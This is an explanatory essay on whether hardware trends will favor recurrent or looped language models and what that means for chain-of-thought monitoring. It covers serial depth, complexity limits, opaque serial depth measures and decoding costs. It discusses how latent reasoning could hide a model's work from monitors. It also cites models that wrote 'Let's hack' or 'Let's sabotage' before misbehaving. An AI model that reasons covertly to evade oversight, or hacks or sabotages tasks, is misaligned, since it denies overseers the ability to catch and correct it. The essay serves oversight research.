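# Will future hardware favor deep recurrent computation in AI models?

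## Serial depth, recurrence and how chips run language models

The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that have to happen one after another because each depends on the result of the last. Adding up a thousand numbers takes 999 additions, but a machine with enough adders can add them in pairs and finish in ten rounds, so the serial depth is only ten. A harder case is squaring a number a thousand times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by some large number whose factors are secret. Nobody knows a way to do that in many fewer than a thousand rounds.

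Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do long sequential work in two places: in the text they write on the way to an answer, which people can read, and in the internal numbers behind each word, which people mostly cannot. Today's chips perform many calculations side by side far more cheaply than they perform many in sequence, and that has favored models that do their longest sequential work in writing. Recurrent designs, which feed a model's internal results back in for further processing, would move some of that work inside. Future hardware might make such designs competitive. That would matter for safety as well as engineering, because developers catch misbehavior partly by reading what a model writes while it works, and the more reasoning a model can do internally, the less its text tells them. The question became pressing in September 2026,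 when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a form of recurrence, as Hashim (2026) recounted in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

### The forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. The original model had six layers on its output side; large models now have around a hundred.

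Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step, the layer computes three short lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. This moves information between tokens. In the feed-forward step, a small network transforms each token's numbers separately. At the top of the stack, the model converts the last token's numbers into probabilities for the next token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass.

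The layers have to run in order, since layer 5 needs the output of layer 4, but a chip can process the tokens in parallel. Layer 5 at token 900 needs the layer-4 results for tokens 1 to 900, which all become ready at the same time, so the chip can handle the whole text in a few large matrix multiplications per layer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) draws this as a grid, with tokens running left to right and layers running bottom to top. Information moves upward, or upward and to the right, but never down.

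Training takes full advantage of this. The training text already exists, and a mask hides later tokens from earlier ones, so a single pass over a document produces a prediction that can be graded at every position. Reading a user's prompt, known as prefill, is parallel for the same reason. Producing new text, known as decoding, is sequential because each token depends on the one before it, which does not exist until the model has chosen it. Each new token therefore needs its own forward pass.

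The machine stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the cache's size in bytes for one text as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2. (Heads are parallel copies of the attention step. The first 2 counts keys and values, and the last is the two bytes that each number occupies.) For Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, the cache takes 42.9 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens, and the weights take 140 GB.

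### How transformers displaced recurrent networks

Before 2017 the standard language model was a recurrent neural network, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary called its hidden state. The state after token t depends on the previous state and the new token, written h<sub>t</sub> = f(h<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>). The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the states must therefore be computed one by one, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text however many processors are available. Vaswani and colleagues counted the sequential operations each layer requires as O(n) for a recurrent network reading n tokens and O(1), a constant, for attention. Their larger attention-based model trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors (GPUs). It scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation,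 against 26.3 for an ensemble of Google's earlier recurrent systems that had taken about eight times as much arithmetic to train. Attention also links distant words directly, while recurrent networks had trouble learning those connections. However, the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, because it compares every pair of positions.

### Chain of thought as a source of serial steps

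A transformer's layer count limits the sequential work it can do for any one token, but the model can do more by writing out intermediate results. Each token it writes enters at layer 1 on the next pass, which makes a result from the top layer available to the layers below. This text is called the model's chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that an ordinary transformer has no other route from later layers back to earlier ones. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 100,000 layer steps in sequence, although whatever passes from the top layer back to the bottom must fit into a single token each time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that the extra steps enlarge the set of problems a transformer of fixed depth can solve.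 They also found large gains in accuracy on tasks such as the repeated squaring described above.

This arrangement also helps overseers. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads the working and flags anything suspicious so that developers can block or review the action. Suspicious reasoning can be easy to spot. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. They give two reasons why monitoring works. Models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to, though further training might remove this habit. On hard enough tasks, they also have to think out loud because the sequential work does not fit inside one forward pass.

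The necessity argument is the one that depends on architecture, and it has gaps even for ordinary transformers. It implies that some of the reasoning must pass through the text, but the incriminating part could still be left out. A model could in principle give its tokens private meanings, though training on human writing pushes strongly toward the ordinary ones. Some harmful acts may also need little reasoning. Still, monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, depends partly on the forward pass being shallow, which limits latent reasoning. Latent reasoning takes place in a model's internal numbers and never appears as text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calls this limit opaque serial depth and gives a formal measure of it.

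### Three kinds of recurrence

Designs called "recurrent" differ greatly in how much they lengthen the longest chain of computation that never passes through readable text. The diagram below shows this chain for a model with 100 layers and a text of 10,000 tokens.

| Design | Route of the hidden computation | Longest hidden chain | Tokens in parallel during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | up the layers → written token → start again | 100 layer steps | yes |
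| Looped model, four loops | up, up, up, up → written token → start again | 400 | yes |
| Hidden state carried to the next token | up → state → up → state → up … | 1,000,000 | no |
| Linear recurrence | up the layers, each with a running memory that the chip can update in batches | moderately more than 100 | yes |

A looped model sends its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan et al., 2026) gives the core update as h<sub>i+1</sub> = F(h<sub>i</sub>), where F is the shared block, whose weights stay the same on every pass. Looping a block of L layers r times gives the model rL layers of depth from L layers of weights. Huginn, a research model from 2025, loops a block of four layers and keeps separate input and output layers outside the loop. Looping only makes the grid taller. Information still only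 moves up, all known tokens can still be processed together, and hidden depth per token stays at r times what it was, however long the text becomes.

An exception can arise when the passes of the loop share a KV cache. Normally each pass keeps its own keys and values. A designer can save memory by letting the passes share them, but then an early pass at one token may read what a late pass computed at the previous token, so serial computation can build up across tokens. MBaert (2026) argued in the forum post *Recurrent KV-Cache Sharing May Undermine the Bounded-Depth Argument for CoT Monitorability* that a limit on loops per token would then no longer limit the hidden depth of a whole text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), of the safety group Redwood Research, agree in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that depth in this variant grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

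Token-to-token recurrence passes a hidden state from one token's computation into the next, so each token can build on unwritten work done for all the earlier ones. This is the kind of recurrence that lets hidden depth grow with the length of the text. Depth grows fastest when the top layer's result is sent back to the bottom, as in Meta's experimental method COCONUT, which feeds the final hidden state back in where a written token would normally go. Depth is then the number of layers times the number of tokens, and by Sheffield and colleagues' count, a thousand such steps would make it a thousand times that of a single pass. An older style of recurrent layer passes its state to the same layer at the next token, which gives a depth closer to layers plus tokens, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. For the model in the table, that would be about 10,100 steps, far less than a million but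 still a hundred times the ordinary figure.

An ordinary transformer also passes internal numbers from token to token, and *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) even describes the KV cache as the transformer's hidden state. But these numbers never go back to a lower layer. Keys and values from layer 5 feed only layer 5 at later tokens, so a chain of computation through the cache still climbs one layer at a time and reaches the top after 100 steps.

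Linear recurrences look like the old recurrent networks but behave much more like transformers, because a chip can process many tokens in parallel. In the simplest version, each layer keeps a memory S, a square table of numbers, and updates it by S<sub>t</sub> = S<sub>t−1</sub> + v<sub>t</sub>k<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>, which stores the new token's value under its key. The memory after 10,000 tokens is a sum of 10,000 terms, which a chip can add in pairs, like the thousand numbers at the start. Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023) fades old contents before adding new ones. DeltaNet first looks up what the memory holds under the new key and then replaces some or all of it. These updates multiply the memory by something and add something, so two in a row can be combined into a single update of the same form, which makes parallel computation possible. An ordinary recurrent network lacks this property because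 it applies a nonlinear function to its state at every token.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned this into a practical training method in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*. Their method splits a text into chunks, typically of 64 or 128 tokens, processes each chunk with matrix multiplications, and passes the memory from each chunk to the next. They used it to train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

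Although such a model looks deeply recurrent when it decodes, updating its memory one token at a time, these updates add little real depth because the same result can be computed in far fewer sequential steps. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that Mamba and its relatives face nearly the same limits as transformers in tracking a changing situation. Mozer and colleagues report that some later variants of DeltaNet do better. Sheffield and colleagues rate the increase in hidden depth as moderate for both Mamba and DeltaNet, including Kimi-K3, a recent open-weight model that uses a gated DeltaNet.

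Mozer and colleagues generalize from cases like these that a model that can update an arbitrary state indefinitely has to process its training text in sequence, rather than train on all tokens at once. If they are right, the design that most threatens oversight is also the one least suited to current chips.

### What limits a chip

Four quantities govern how fast a machine runs a language model. The arithmetic rate is how many operations it performs per second, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second it can read from memory. Memory capacity is how many bytes it can hold. Latency is the time one step takes from start to finish, however many others run beside it. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, combine them in *Efficient LLM Inference* into a simple estimate for decoding:

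time per token = max(operations ÷ arithmetic rate, bytes read ÷ bandwidth) + waiting time

The larger of the two terms inside the bracket determines the speed, because a chip can calculate and read at the same time. Their reference chip, modeled on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, performs 2.25 quadrillion operations per second and reads 4 trillion bytes per second, so it can do about 560 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. In prefill, the chip uses each weight it reads for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is usually the limit and faster arithmetic would help. In decoding for a single user, it uses each weight for only one token, which takes one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic units are then idle nearly all the time, and only more bandwidth would speed up decoding.

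Operators partly offset this by batching, which means decoding many users' texts together so that they read each weight once for all of them. The number of texts is the batch size. The benefit is limited because each text has its own KV cache, which the chip must also read. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, Davies and colleagues found about 42 operations per byte at a batch size of 32, still far below 560.

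Memory capacity also limits batch size. With 64,000 tokens of context, each user of that model needs 15.75 GB of cache, and 32 users plus the weights need 881 GB. The reference chip holds 96 GB, so serving them takes at least ten chips. Its memory is HBM, large stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SRAM sits on the processor chip itself and is much faster, but it holds much less. The all-SRAM chip in the same study reads 117 trillion bytes per second but holds only half a gigabyte.

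Spreading a model over many chips adds latency, because the chips must exchange partial results before any of them can continue. Ma and Patterson (2026), at Google, observe in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the messages sent during decoding are small and frequent, so network latency matters more than bandwidth. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds when more than sixteen chips are involved. The resulting delay per layer, written τ, is 4.5 microseconds regardless of the amount of arithmetic. In a model with 80 layers, this adds up to 360 microseconds per token, which would limit a user to about 2,800 tokens per second even if computation and memory access took no time.

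These limits affect recurrent designs differently. Looping a block more times requires no additional weights in memory, but every loop repeats the block's arithmetic and per-layer delay for each token. Carrying a hidden state from token to token adds little to decoding, which is already sequential, but it slows training and prefill because the chip can no longer spread one text's tokens across its arithmetic units.

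## What theory says serial depth buys, and how much of it can be hidden

Extra loops and carried hidden states take time, so developers have reason to use them only if more serial depth lets a model do more. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware they require, partly answers whether it does. Some problems appear to need more sequential steps than a transformer has layers, and a model can get the missing steps by looping, carrying a hidden state or writing intermediate tokens. Researchers have used the same theory to measure how much sequential work a model can do between one readable token and the next.

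### Why a fixed stack of layers is limited

Theorists study transformers by comparing them with circuits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the comparison works because a transformer, like a circuit, computes in a fixed number of highly parallel stages. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes zeros and ones as inputs and outputs a zero or a one. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is how long the circuit takes to run if every gate acts as soon as its inputs are ready. A threshold gate checks whether at least k of its inputs are ones, so a single gate can take a majority vote over a thousand inputs.

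The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that doesn't depend on the input's length and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers can solve only problems in this class when they answer without writing anything first. Their proof converts the transformer into a circuit. It assumes that the input has n tokens and that every number in the model has about log n bits, enough to record a position in the text. An operation on a few such numbers, such as multiplying two of them, then has at most a fixed power of n possible inputs, so a circuit can look up the answer in a table a few gates deep. Attention also has to add up n numbers, one for each token, which threshold gates can do at constant depth. Each layer therefore adds a fixed number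 of gate levels. Since the number of layers does not change with the length of the text, neither does the depth of the circuit.

Running the layers four times instead of once multiplies the depth by four, but the depth is still fixed, so a model with a fixed loop count stays in TC<sup>0</sup>. To go beyond TC<sup>0</sup>, a model has to take more steps on longer inputs.

Real models use 16 or 32 bits for each number, no matter how long the text is. Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that such models fall in an even smaller class, AC<sup>0</sup>, whose circuits have no threshold gates.

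### Counting the steps for a thousand shuffles

Five cups sit in a row, and a list of 1,000 shuffles rearranges them. The task is to decide whether the cups end up in their original order. In mathematics, each shuffle is a permutation, and applying one after another is called composition. Following the cups through the list takes 1,000 updates in a row. But two neighboring shuffles can be combined into one without knowing where the cups were beforehand. Enough helpers can therefore combine the list in pairs, like the thousand numbers in the earlier example, and finish in ten rounds.

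*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows how a transformer can do this pairing. Its construction has 4⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ + 5 layers for an input of n tokens (the brackets mean rounding up), which is 45 layers for 1,000 shuffles and an end marker. The paper also gives a looped version that runs a block of eight layers once per round, then nine final layers. For the same list, this version needs 89 layer steps but only 17 layers of weights. The same weights work for a list of any length if the model loops one more time whenever the length doubles.

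A model can also write down the order of the cups after every shuffle. Each token then requires only one update, so a small fixed number of layers is enough, but the model has to run 1,000 forward passes. By a theorem in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), writing in proportion to the length of the input is enough for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states could solve in one reading. (The cups have 120 possible orders, hence 120 states.)

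| Design | Method | Layers of weights | Steps in a row | Readable steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, answering at once | combines shuffles in pairs | 45 | 45 layer steps | none |
| Looped model | combines shuffles in pairs, one round per loop | 17 | 89 layer steps | none |
| Chain of thought | one update per written token | a few | 1,000 forward passes | 1,000 |
| Hidden state carried to the next token | one update per token read | a few | about 1,000 state updates | none |

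Writing ten tokens would not replace running ten loops. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer stays in TC<sup>0</sup> if the number of written tokens grows only as log n. A circuit can check every possible text of that length in parallel, because there are few enough of them, and keep the one the model would have written.

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training might still fail to find them. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 shuffles. They measured how far into a list each model still gave the right running result at least 95% of the time, and kept the best of several runs. Each doubling of that length took 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their construction. The models, which were trained only on this task, had thus learned something about as efficient as pairing. Making them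 wider helped far less. At six layers, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles.

Li and colleagues compared transformers with and without written steps on the same kind of task. The models that wrote steps succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers, while the others failed unless they were very deep.

### Inherently serial problems

Pairing reduces the depth needed for the cups, but nobody knows a comparable trick for the repeated squaring described earlier. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem parallel if it lies inside the class TC, which allows a circuit's depth to grow as some power of log n, and inherently serial if it lies outside. By this definition the cups are a parallel problem. Li and colleagues use "inherently serial" more broadly, for problems where constant depth is probably not enough, so they include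 composing permutations too.

How much an extra loop helps a looped model depends on whether the problem has a shortcut. Each extra loop of Merrill and Sabharwal's eight-layer block doubles the number of shuffles the model can handle. On a problem with no shortcut, each extra loop adds only the same few steps as the one before, so doubling the number of loops would at best double the length of the problem the model can handle.

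Liu and colleagues' simplest example of an inherently serial problem is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight fixed rules determine a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. The task is to find the state of one cell after N updates. Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, so a general way to skip ahead in it would work for every other computation too. Colliding billiard balls can also imitate a computer, so predicting their motion exactly is serial for the same reason. Liu and colleagues conjecture that making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial as well.

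From this they derive the serial scaling hypothesis, which holds that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They list recurrent networks, repeated layers and chain of thought as ways to add serial computation. Repeated layers do this only if the number of repeats grows with the size of the problem.

Running in many steps does not by itself give a model the power of serial computation. Liu and colleagues proved that a diffusion model, which produces its output by repeatedly refining noise, stays in TC<sup>0</sup> if the refining network is in TC<sup>0</sup>, even with unlimited refinements.

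They also ask hardware designers for faster processors with lower latency, in addition to more parallel ones. They want high clock rates and less time spent moving data, and they cite Cerebras's CS-3, a computer built around a single wafer-sized chip, for its very fast on-chip memory. They support the request with Amdahl's law. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole job more than ten times faster.

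This is a good argument for lower latency but a weaker one for hidden recurrence, because writing tokens is sequential too. A chip that finishes each step sooner would speed up a written chain of thought as well as a recurrent loop.

### The parallelism tradeoff

Training at large scale depends on parallelism, and Merrill and Sabharwal suspected in 2022 that parallelism itself causes the limits they had proved. Those limits are stated in terms of TC<sup>0</sup>, roughly the class of problems that a machine could solve in constant time if it had enough processors. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, they speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will face similar limits. Mamba, whose memory is easily parallelized, fits this pattern. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggested, without evidence, that the limits might help learning by narrowing the range of functions a model has to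 consider.

Their later work on logarithmic depth shows that the tradeoff is gradual. If the usual conjectures hold, a looped model can solve problems outside TC<sup>0</sup> with a number of loops that grows only as log n, and it can still process all the tokens of a training text together. Besides the cups problem, such a model can determine whether a path connects two points in a network, which resembles following a chain of logical inferences. It records which pairs of points are within one step of each other, then two, then four, and so on. But logarithmic depth is not enough for the hardest problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, unless all efficiently solvable problems turn out to be highly parallelizable.

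The layer count also makes the network result look more practical than it is. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for a network of 128 points and 80 layers for one of 2.1 billion. But for n points, their construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is 2.1 million tokens for 128 points.

### How much these limits matter in practice

The theorems concern exact answers to every instance of a problem as inputs grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that transformers may handle short inputs easily, and Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel method may solve most real cases or come close enough. In the cups example, the 2025 formula gives a limit of about 262,000 tokens for a transformer with 80 layers and about 8.4 million for one with 100. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 440,000 for 80 layers, ignoring the rounding.) Current models could therefore track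 very long lists of shuffles in one pass if they had learned to. Limited depth is more likely to matter on problems without a shortcut, where the number of steps a model can take grows only in proportion to its number of layers.

Most of these limits also rest on unproved conjectures. The cup problem is as hard as any in NC<sup>1</sup>, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. It lies outside TC<sup>0</sup> only if the two classes differ. Liu and colleagues likewise have to assume that TC is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length.

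Experts have good reasons for such beliefs but are sometimes wrong. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain search problems take. In November both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reported lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation and raising it to 96% after the proof. Neither result settles how TC<sup>0</sup>, TC and P are related. If TC<sup>0</sup> turned out to equal NC<sup>1</sup>, shallow circuits for the cups would exist, but models would not necessarily have learned them.

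Chen and colleagues (2024) proved one limit without such an assumption by analyzing how much information tokens can pass to one another as they move up the layers. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) summarizes their result as showing that tasks that chain together more steps than the model has layers are exponentially harder without a chain of thought. Chen and colleagues' proof covers models in which tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, as in today's chatbots. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that proving similar limits for models in which tokens also receive information from later tokens would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

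The most important objection for the future of recurrence is that models can already take serial steps by writing tokens. Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. Each token records the output of one gate, and attention looks up the earlier outputs the gate needs. Theory therefore gives no reason to think that serial work has to be hidden.

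Hidden steps could still be more efficient. On the cups, a looped model does in 89 layer steps what the written method does in 1,000 forward passes, though this advantage depends on the pairing trick. A hidden state can also carry more information than a token. Google's small open-weight model Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token can convey at most 18 bits. The list of numbers that passes between its layers has 1,152 entries of 16 bits each, so it can hold about a thousand times as much. Experiments would have to show how much of that capacity a model would use.

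### Measuring opaque serial depth

Counting layers gives only a rough idea of how much sequential work a model can hide, because designs differ in what they call a layer and in how much each one does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, instead use the depth of a circuit that computes the same function as the model. Their gates work on whole numbers inside the model rather than single bits. Each gate may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or it may apply a reasonably smooth function to one number. For a network f with S parameters, they define

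Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path through C)

where C ranges over circuits that compute f and whose size is at most polynomial in S. The size limit rules out a giant table that lists the answer to every possible input, since a circuit of that kind could be shallow without doing any reasoning.

Opaque serial depth depends on which points in the computation are treated as interpretable, such as the tokens the model reads and writes. It is the largest depth needed to compute any one of these points from the ones before it. An ordinary transformer that writes for hours has the same opaque serial depth as a single forward pass over its longest text, because the count restarts at every token it writes.

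Finding the shallowest circuit for a function is usually infeasible, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum. The model's own program becomes such a circuit if we break every operation down into gates. A search then works backward from each interpretable point until it reaches another one, and records the longest path. Multiplying or applying a simple function counts as 1 step. Adding k numbers counts as log<sub>2</sub> k steps, rounded up, because gates can add them in pairs.

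Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, sums four numbers in two rounds, and applies a function, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and sums four numbers in two rounds, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

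In 22 of Gemma 3 1B's 26 layers, each token can draw on at most 512 others. The bound for each of these layers is 169, made up of 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward step, 68 for four normalization steps, which rescale a list of numbers to keep it in a standard range, and 2 for two final additions. The other four layers can draw on the whole text, and the bound for each is 181 at the model's maximum text length. Reading in the token and choosing the next one add 48, for a total of 4,490.

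| Model | Layers | Upper bound at maximum text length | Bound per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The number of layers explains nearly all the variation in the bound. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the bound for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates bounds in seconds, compared with hours by hand, but its results are about 28% higher because it misses some simplifications.

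Other architectures can behave very differently. In the table below, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and K the number of reasoning steps. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | How the upper bound grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers, each passing its state to the next token | (L + T) log D |
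| Latent reasoning that feeds the final state back to the first layer | K L (log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | one pass through the network |
| Unreadable memory that persists from one query to the next | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

Looping, as before, multiplies the depth of the looped layers by the loop count unless the loops share a cache.

Mixture-of-experts models score lower. Each layer of such a model contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested a design with 64 experts per layer that uses 11.4 billion of its 91 billion parameters for each token. Their program computed a bound of 4,096 for it, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. The bound is lower mainly because a designer can add parameters by placing more experts side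 by side in a layer, without adding layers.

The models were not well matched, however. The expert model had 28 layers and Gemma 48, and scaling Gemma's bound to 28 layers would alone reduce it to about 6,600. The expert model also had a simpler design and handled only 512 tokens, against Gemma's 128,000, though text length has little effect on the bound. The result shows that this particular model is shallow, but not that dividing a layer into experts makes the layer shallower.

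### Redwood's version

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research adapted the measure so that companies could disclose it. Their gates may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have at most 10<sup>26</sup> gates. For a standard transformer they give a rule of thumb:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log<sub>2</sub> D⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> T⌉ + 17)

For Gemma 3 1B this gives 1,976, and Redwood's detailed calculation gives 1,954. Both are less than half of DeepMind's 4,490 for the same model, because Redwood's more flexible gates can merge several operations into one and handle two 16-bit numbers at a time. Redwood also lets most of the normalization run alongside other work. Depths are therefore comparable only within one version of the measure, and Redwood suggests that developers of secret architectures report theirs as a multiple of a public model's.

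The two groups also differ over what counts as readable, which can matter far more than a factor of two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to the user's judgment, but suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, and considering how training shaped it. Redwood wanted a rule that a company could apply before training begins. Under its rule, a token counts as readable if the model first learned to use it by imitating human-understandable material, and the developer has neither extended the model's output beyond such tokens nor retrained the model to use them for another kind of data.

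Redwood's rule counts a chain of thought as readable even if heavy reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough of this training could make the text less interpretable. Some models pass along a weighted blend of several possible tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would call that blend interpretable, but Redwood would not, and its measure treats these models like COCONUT.

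Redwood's figures show that depth in open-weight models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the parameters used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Redwood expects depth to rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Looping a whole model twice would double depth at once. None of the open-weight models that reason in text exceeds 17,000 on Redwood's measure, and OpenAI has described Astra's depth in similar terms, relative to GPT-4.

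### What an upper bound leaves open

A low bound strengthens the case that long sequential reasoning has to pass through the text. A high bound is much less informative, because a model may not use its depth for anything like reasoning. In the Gemma layer described above, 40% of the depth came from normalization. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, is a more extreme case. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a rescaling procedure with a depth of 100, for a total of 12,200. The procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Redwood considers the resulting high score a flaw in the measure, but it considers the extra depth of Kimi-K3 a real concern.

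The bound also doesn't show which sequential procedures a model learned in training. The transformers that learned to compose shuffles were trained on 100 million examples of exactly that task. A general-purpose model might have enough depth for a long hidden plan but never have learned to make one. Further training might also teach it to use the same depth better, which would improve its hidden reasoning without changing the bound.

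A low bound does not prove safety either, since a single forward pass can consider many possibilities in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also caution that a readable intermediate result is only a snapshot of the computation. If one draft from a text diffusion model gives the answer as 8 and the next as 7, a reader can tell that the model changed its answer but not why.

Researchers can test hidden reasoning more directly by giving a model problems to answer without writing anything first. Redwood recommends using such tests alongside the depth measure. However, the tests require a finished model, and a low score may only mean that the model did not use its full ability.

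## Calculating what an extra loop costs on a given machine

Loops and written tokens both supply serial steps, so a developer choosing between them needs to know what each costs. During decoding the cost is mainly time, which a short formula estimates:

time per token = max(bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth, operations ÷ arithmetic rate) + executed layers × τ

This is Davies and colleagues' estimate, with the waiting time split into a fixed delay τ for each executed layer. A layer counts each time it runs, so a 24-layer block that runs four times counts as 96 layers. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, develops a more detailed version and compares it with the speeds of commercial services.

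### When each term dominates

Reading usually sets the pace when a machine serves few users, or when their texts are long. A larger batch adds arithmetic, at two operations per weight for each text, but no extra reading of weights. For short texts, reading and arithmetic take equally long at what Erdil calls the critical batch size:

b* = bytes per weight × arithmetic rate ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

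Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2 quadrillion operations per second on one-byte weights and reads 3.3 TB per second, so b* is about 300. Below b*, adding a text takes almost no extra time if the texts are short, but above it each new text slows down all the others. Looping doesn't change b*, because each extra pass increases reading and arithmetic in the same proportion.

The delay τ covers the time the processor takes to start each operation and the time chips that share a layer take to exchange data. More bandwidth or faster arithmetic reduces neither. The delay therefore matters most when a model runs on so many chips that each has little data to read.

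Using N chips divides the reading and the arithmetic by N, but the exchanges take longer because more chips take part. In Erdil's simplest version, each exchange involves about √N chips, each layer needs four exchanges, and a message takes t ≈ 1 microsecond (µs) to reach the next chip:

time per token = layers × 4 × 2t × (√N − 1) + reading time on one chip ÷ N

Beyond some number of chips, adding more makes decoding slower. For the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the best number of H100s is 26, which gives at most 234 tokens per second. With the best number of chips, the time is roughly

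3 × (layers × 4t)<sup>2/3</sup> × (reading time on one chip)<sup>1/3</sup>

Doubling the bandwidth therefore shortens the time by only about 20%, while halving the message time shortens it by about 37%. As evidence, Erdil points to chips from the company Groq, which read their on-chip memory up to 24 times as fast as an H100 reads its HBM but produced tokens only two to three times as fast as the quickest Nvidia-based services. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, so the simple formula fits this case well.

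### A 32-layer model with a looped middle

Suppose a model has 32 layers of equal size and 8 GB of weights, and runs on one chip that reads 8 TB per second. With one user, a short text and no other delays, each token takes 1 millisecond (ms). If the model instead runs its middle 24 layers four times and the other eight once, it executes 8 + 4 × 24 = 104 layers for each token. The looped block is 6 GB, far too large for the processor's own memory, so the chip has to fetch it again on every pass.

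| Model | Weights stored | Layers executed | Weights read per token | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, no loop | 8 GB | 32 | 8 GB | 1 ms |
| 32 layers, middle 24 run four times | 8 GB | 104 | 26 GB | 3.25 ms |
| 104 layers, no loop | 26 GB | 104 | 26 GB | 3.25 ms |

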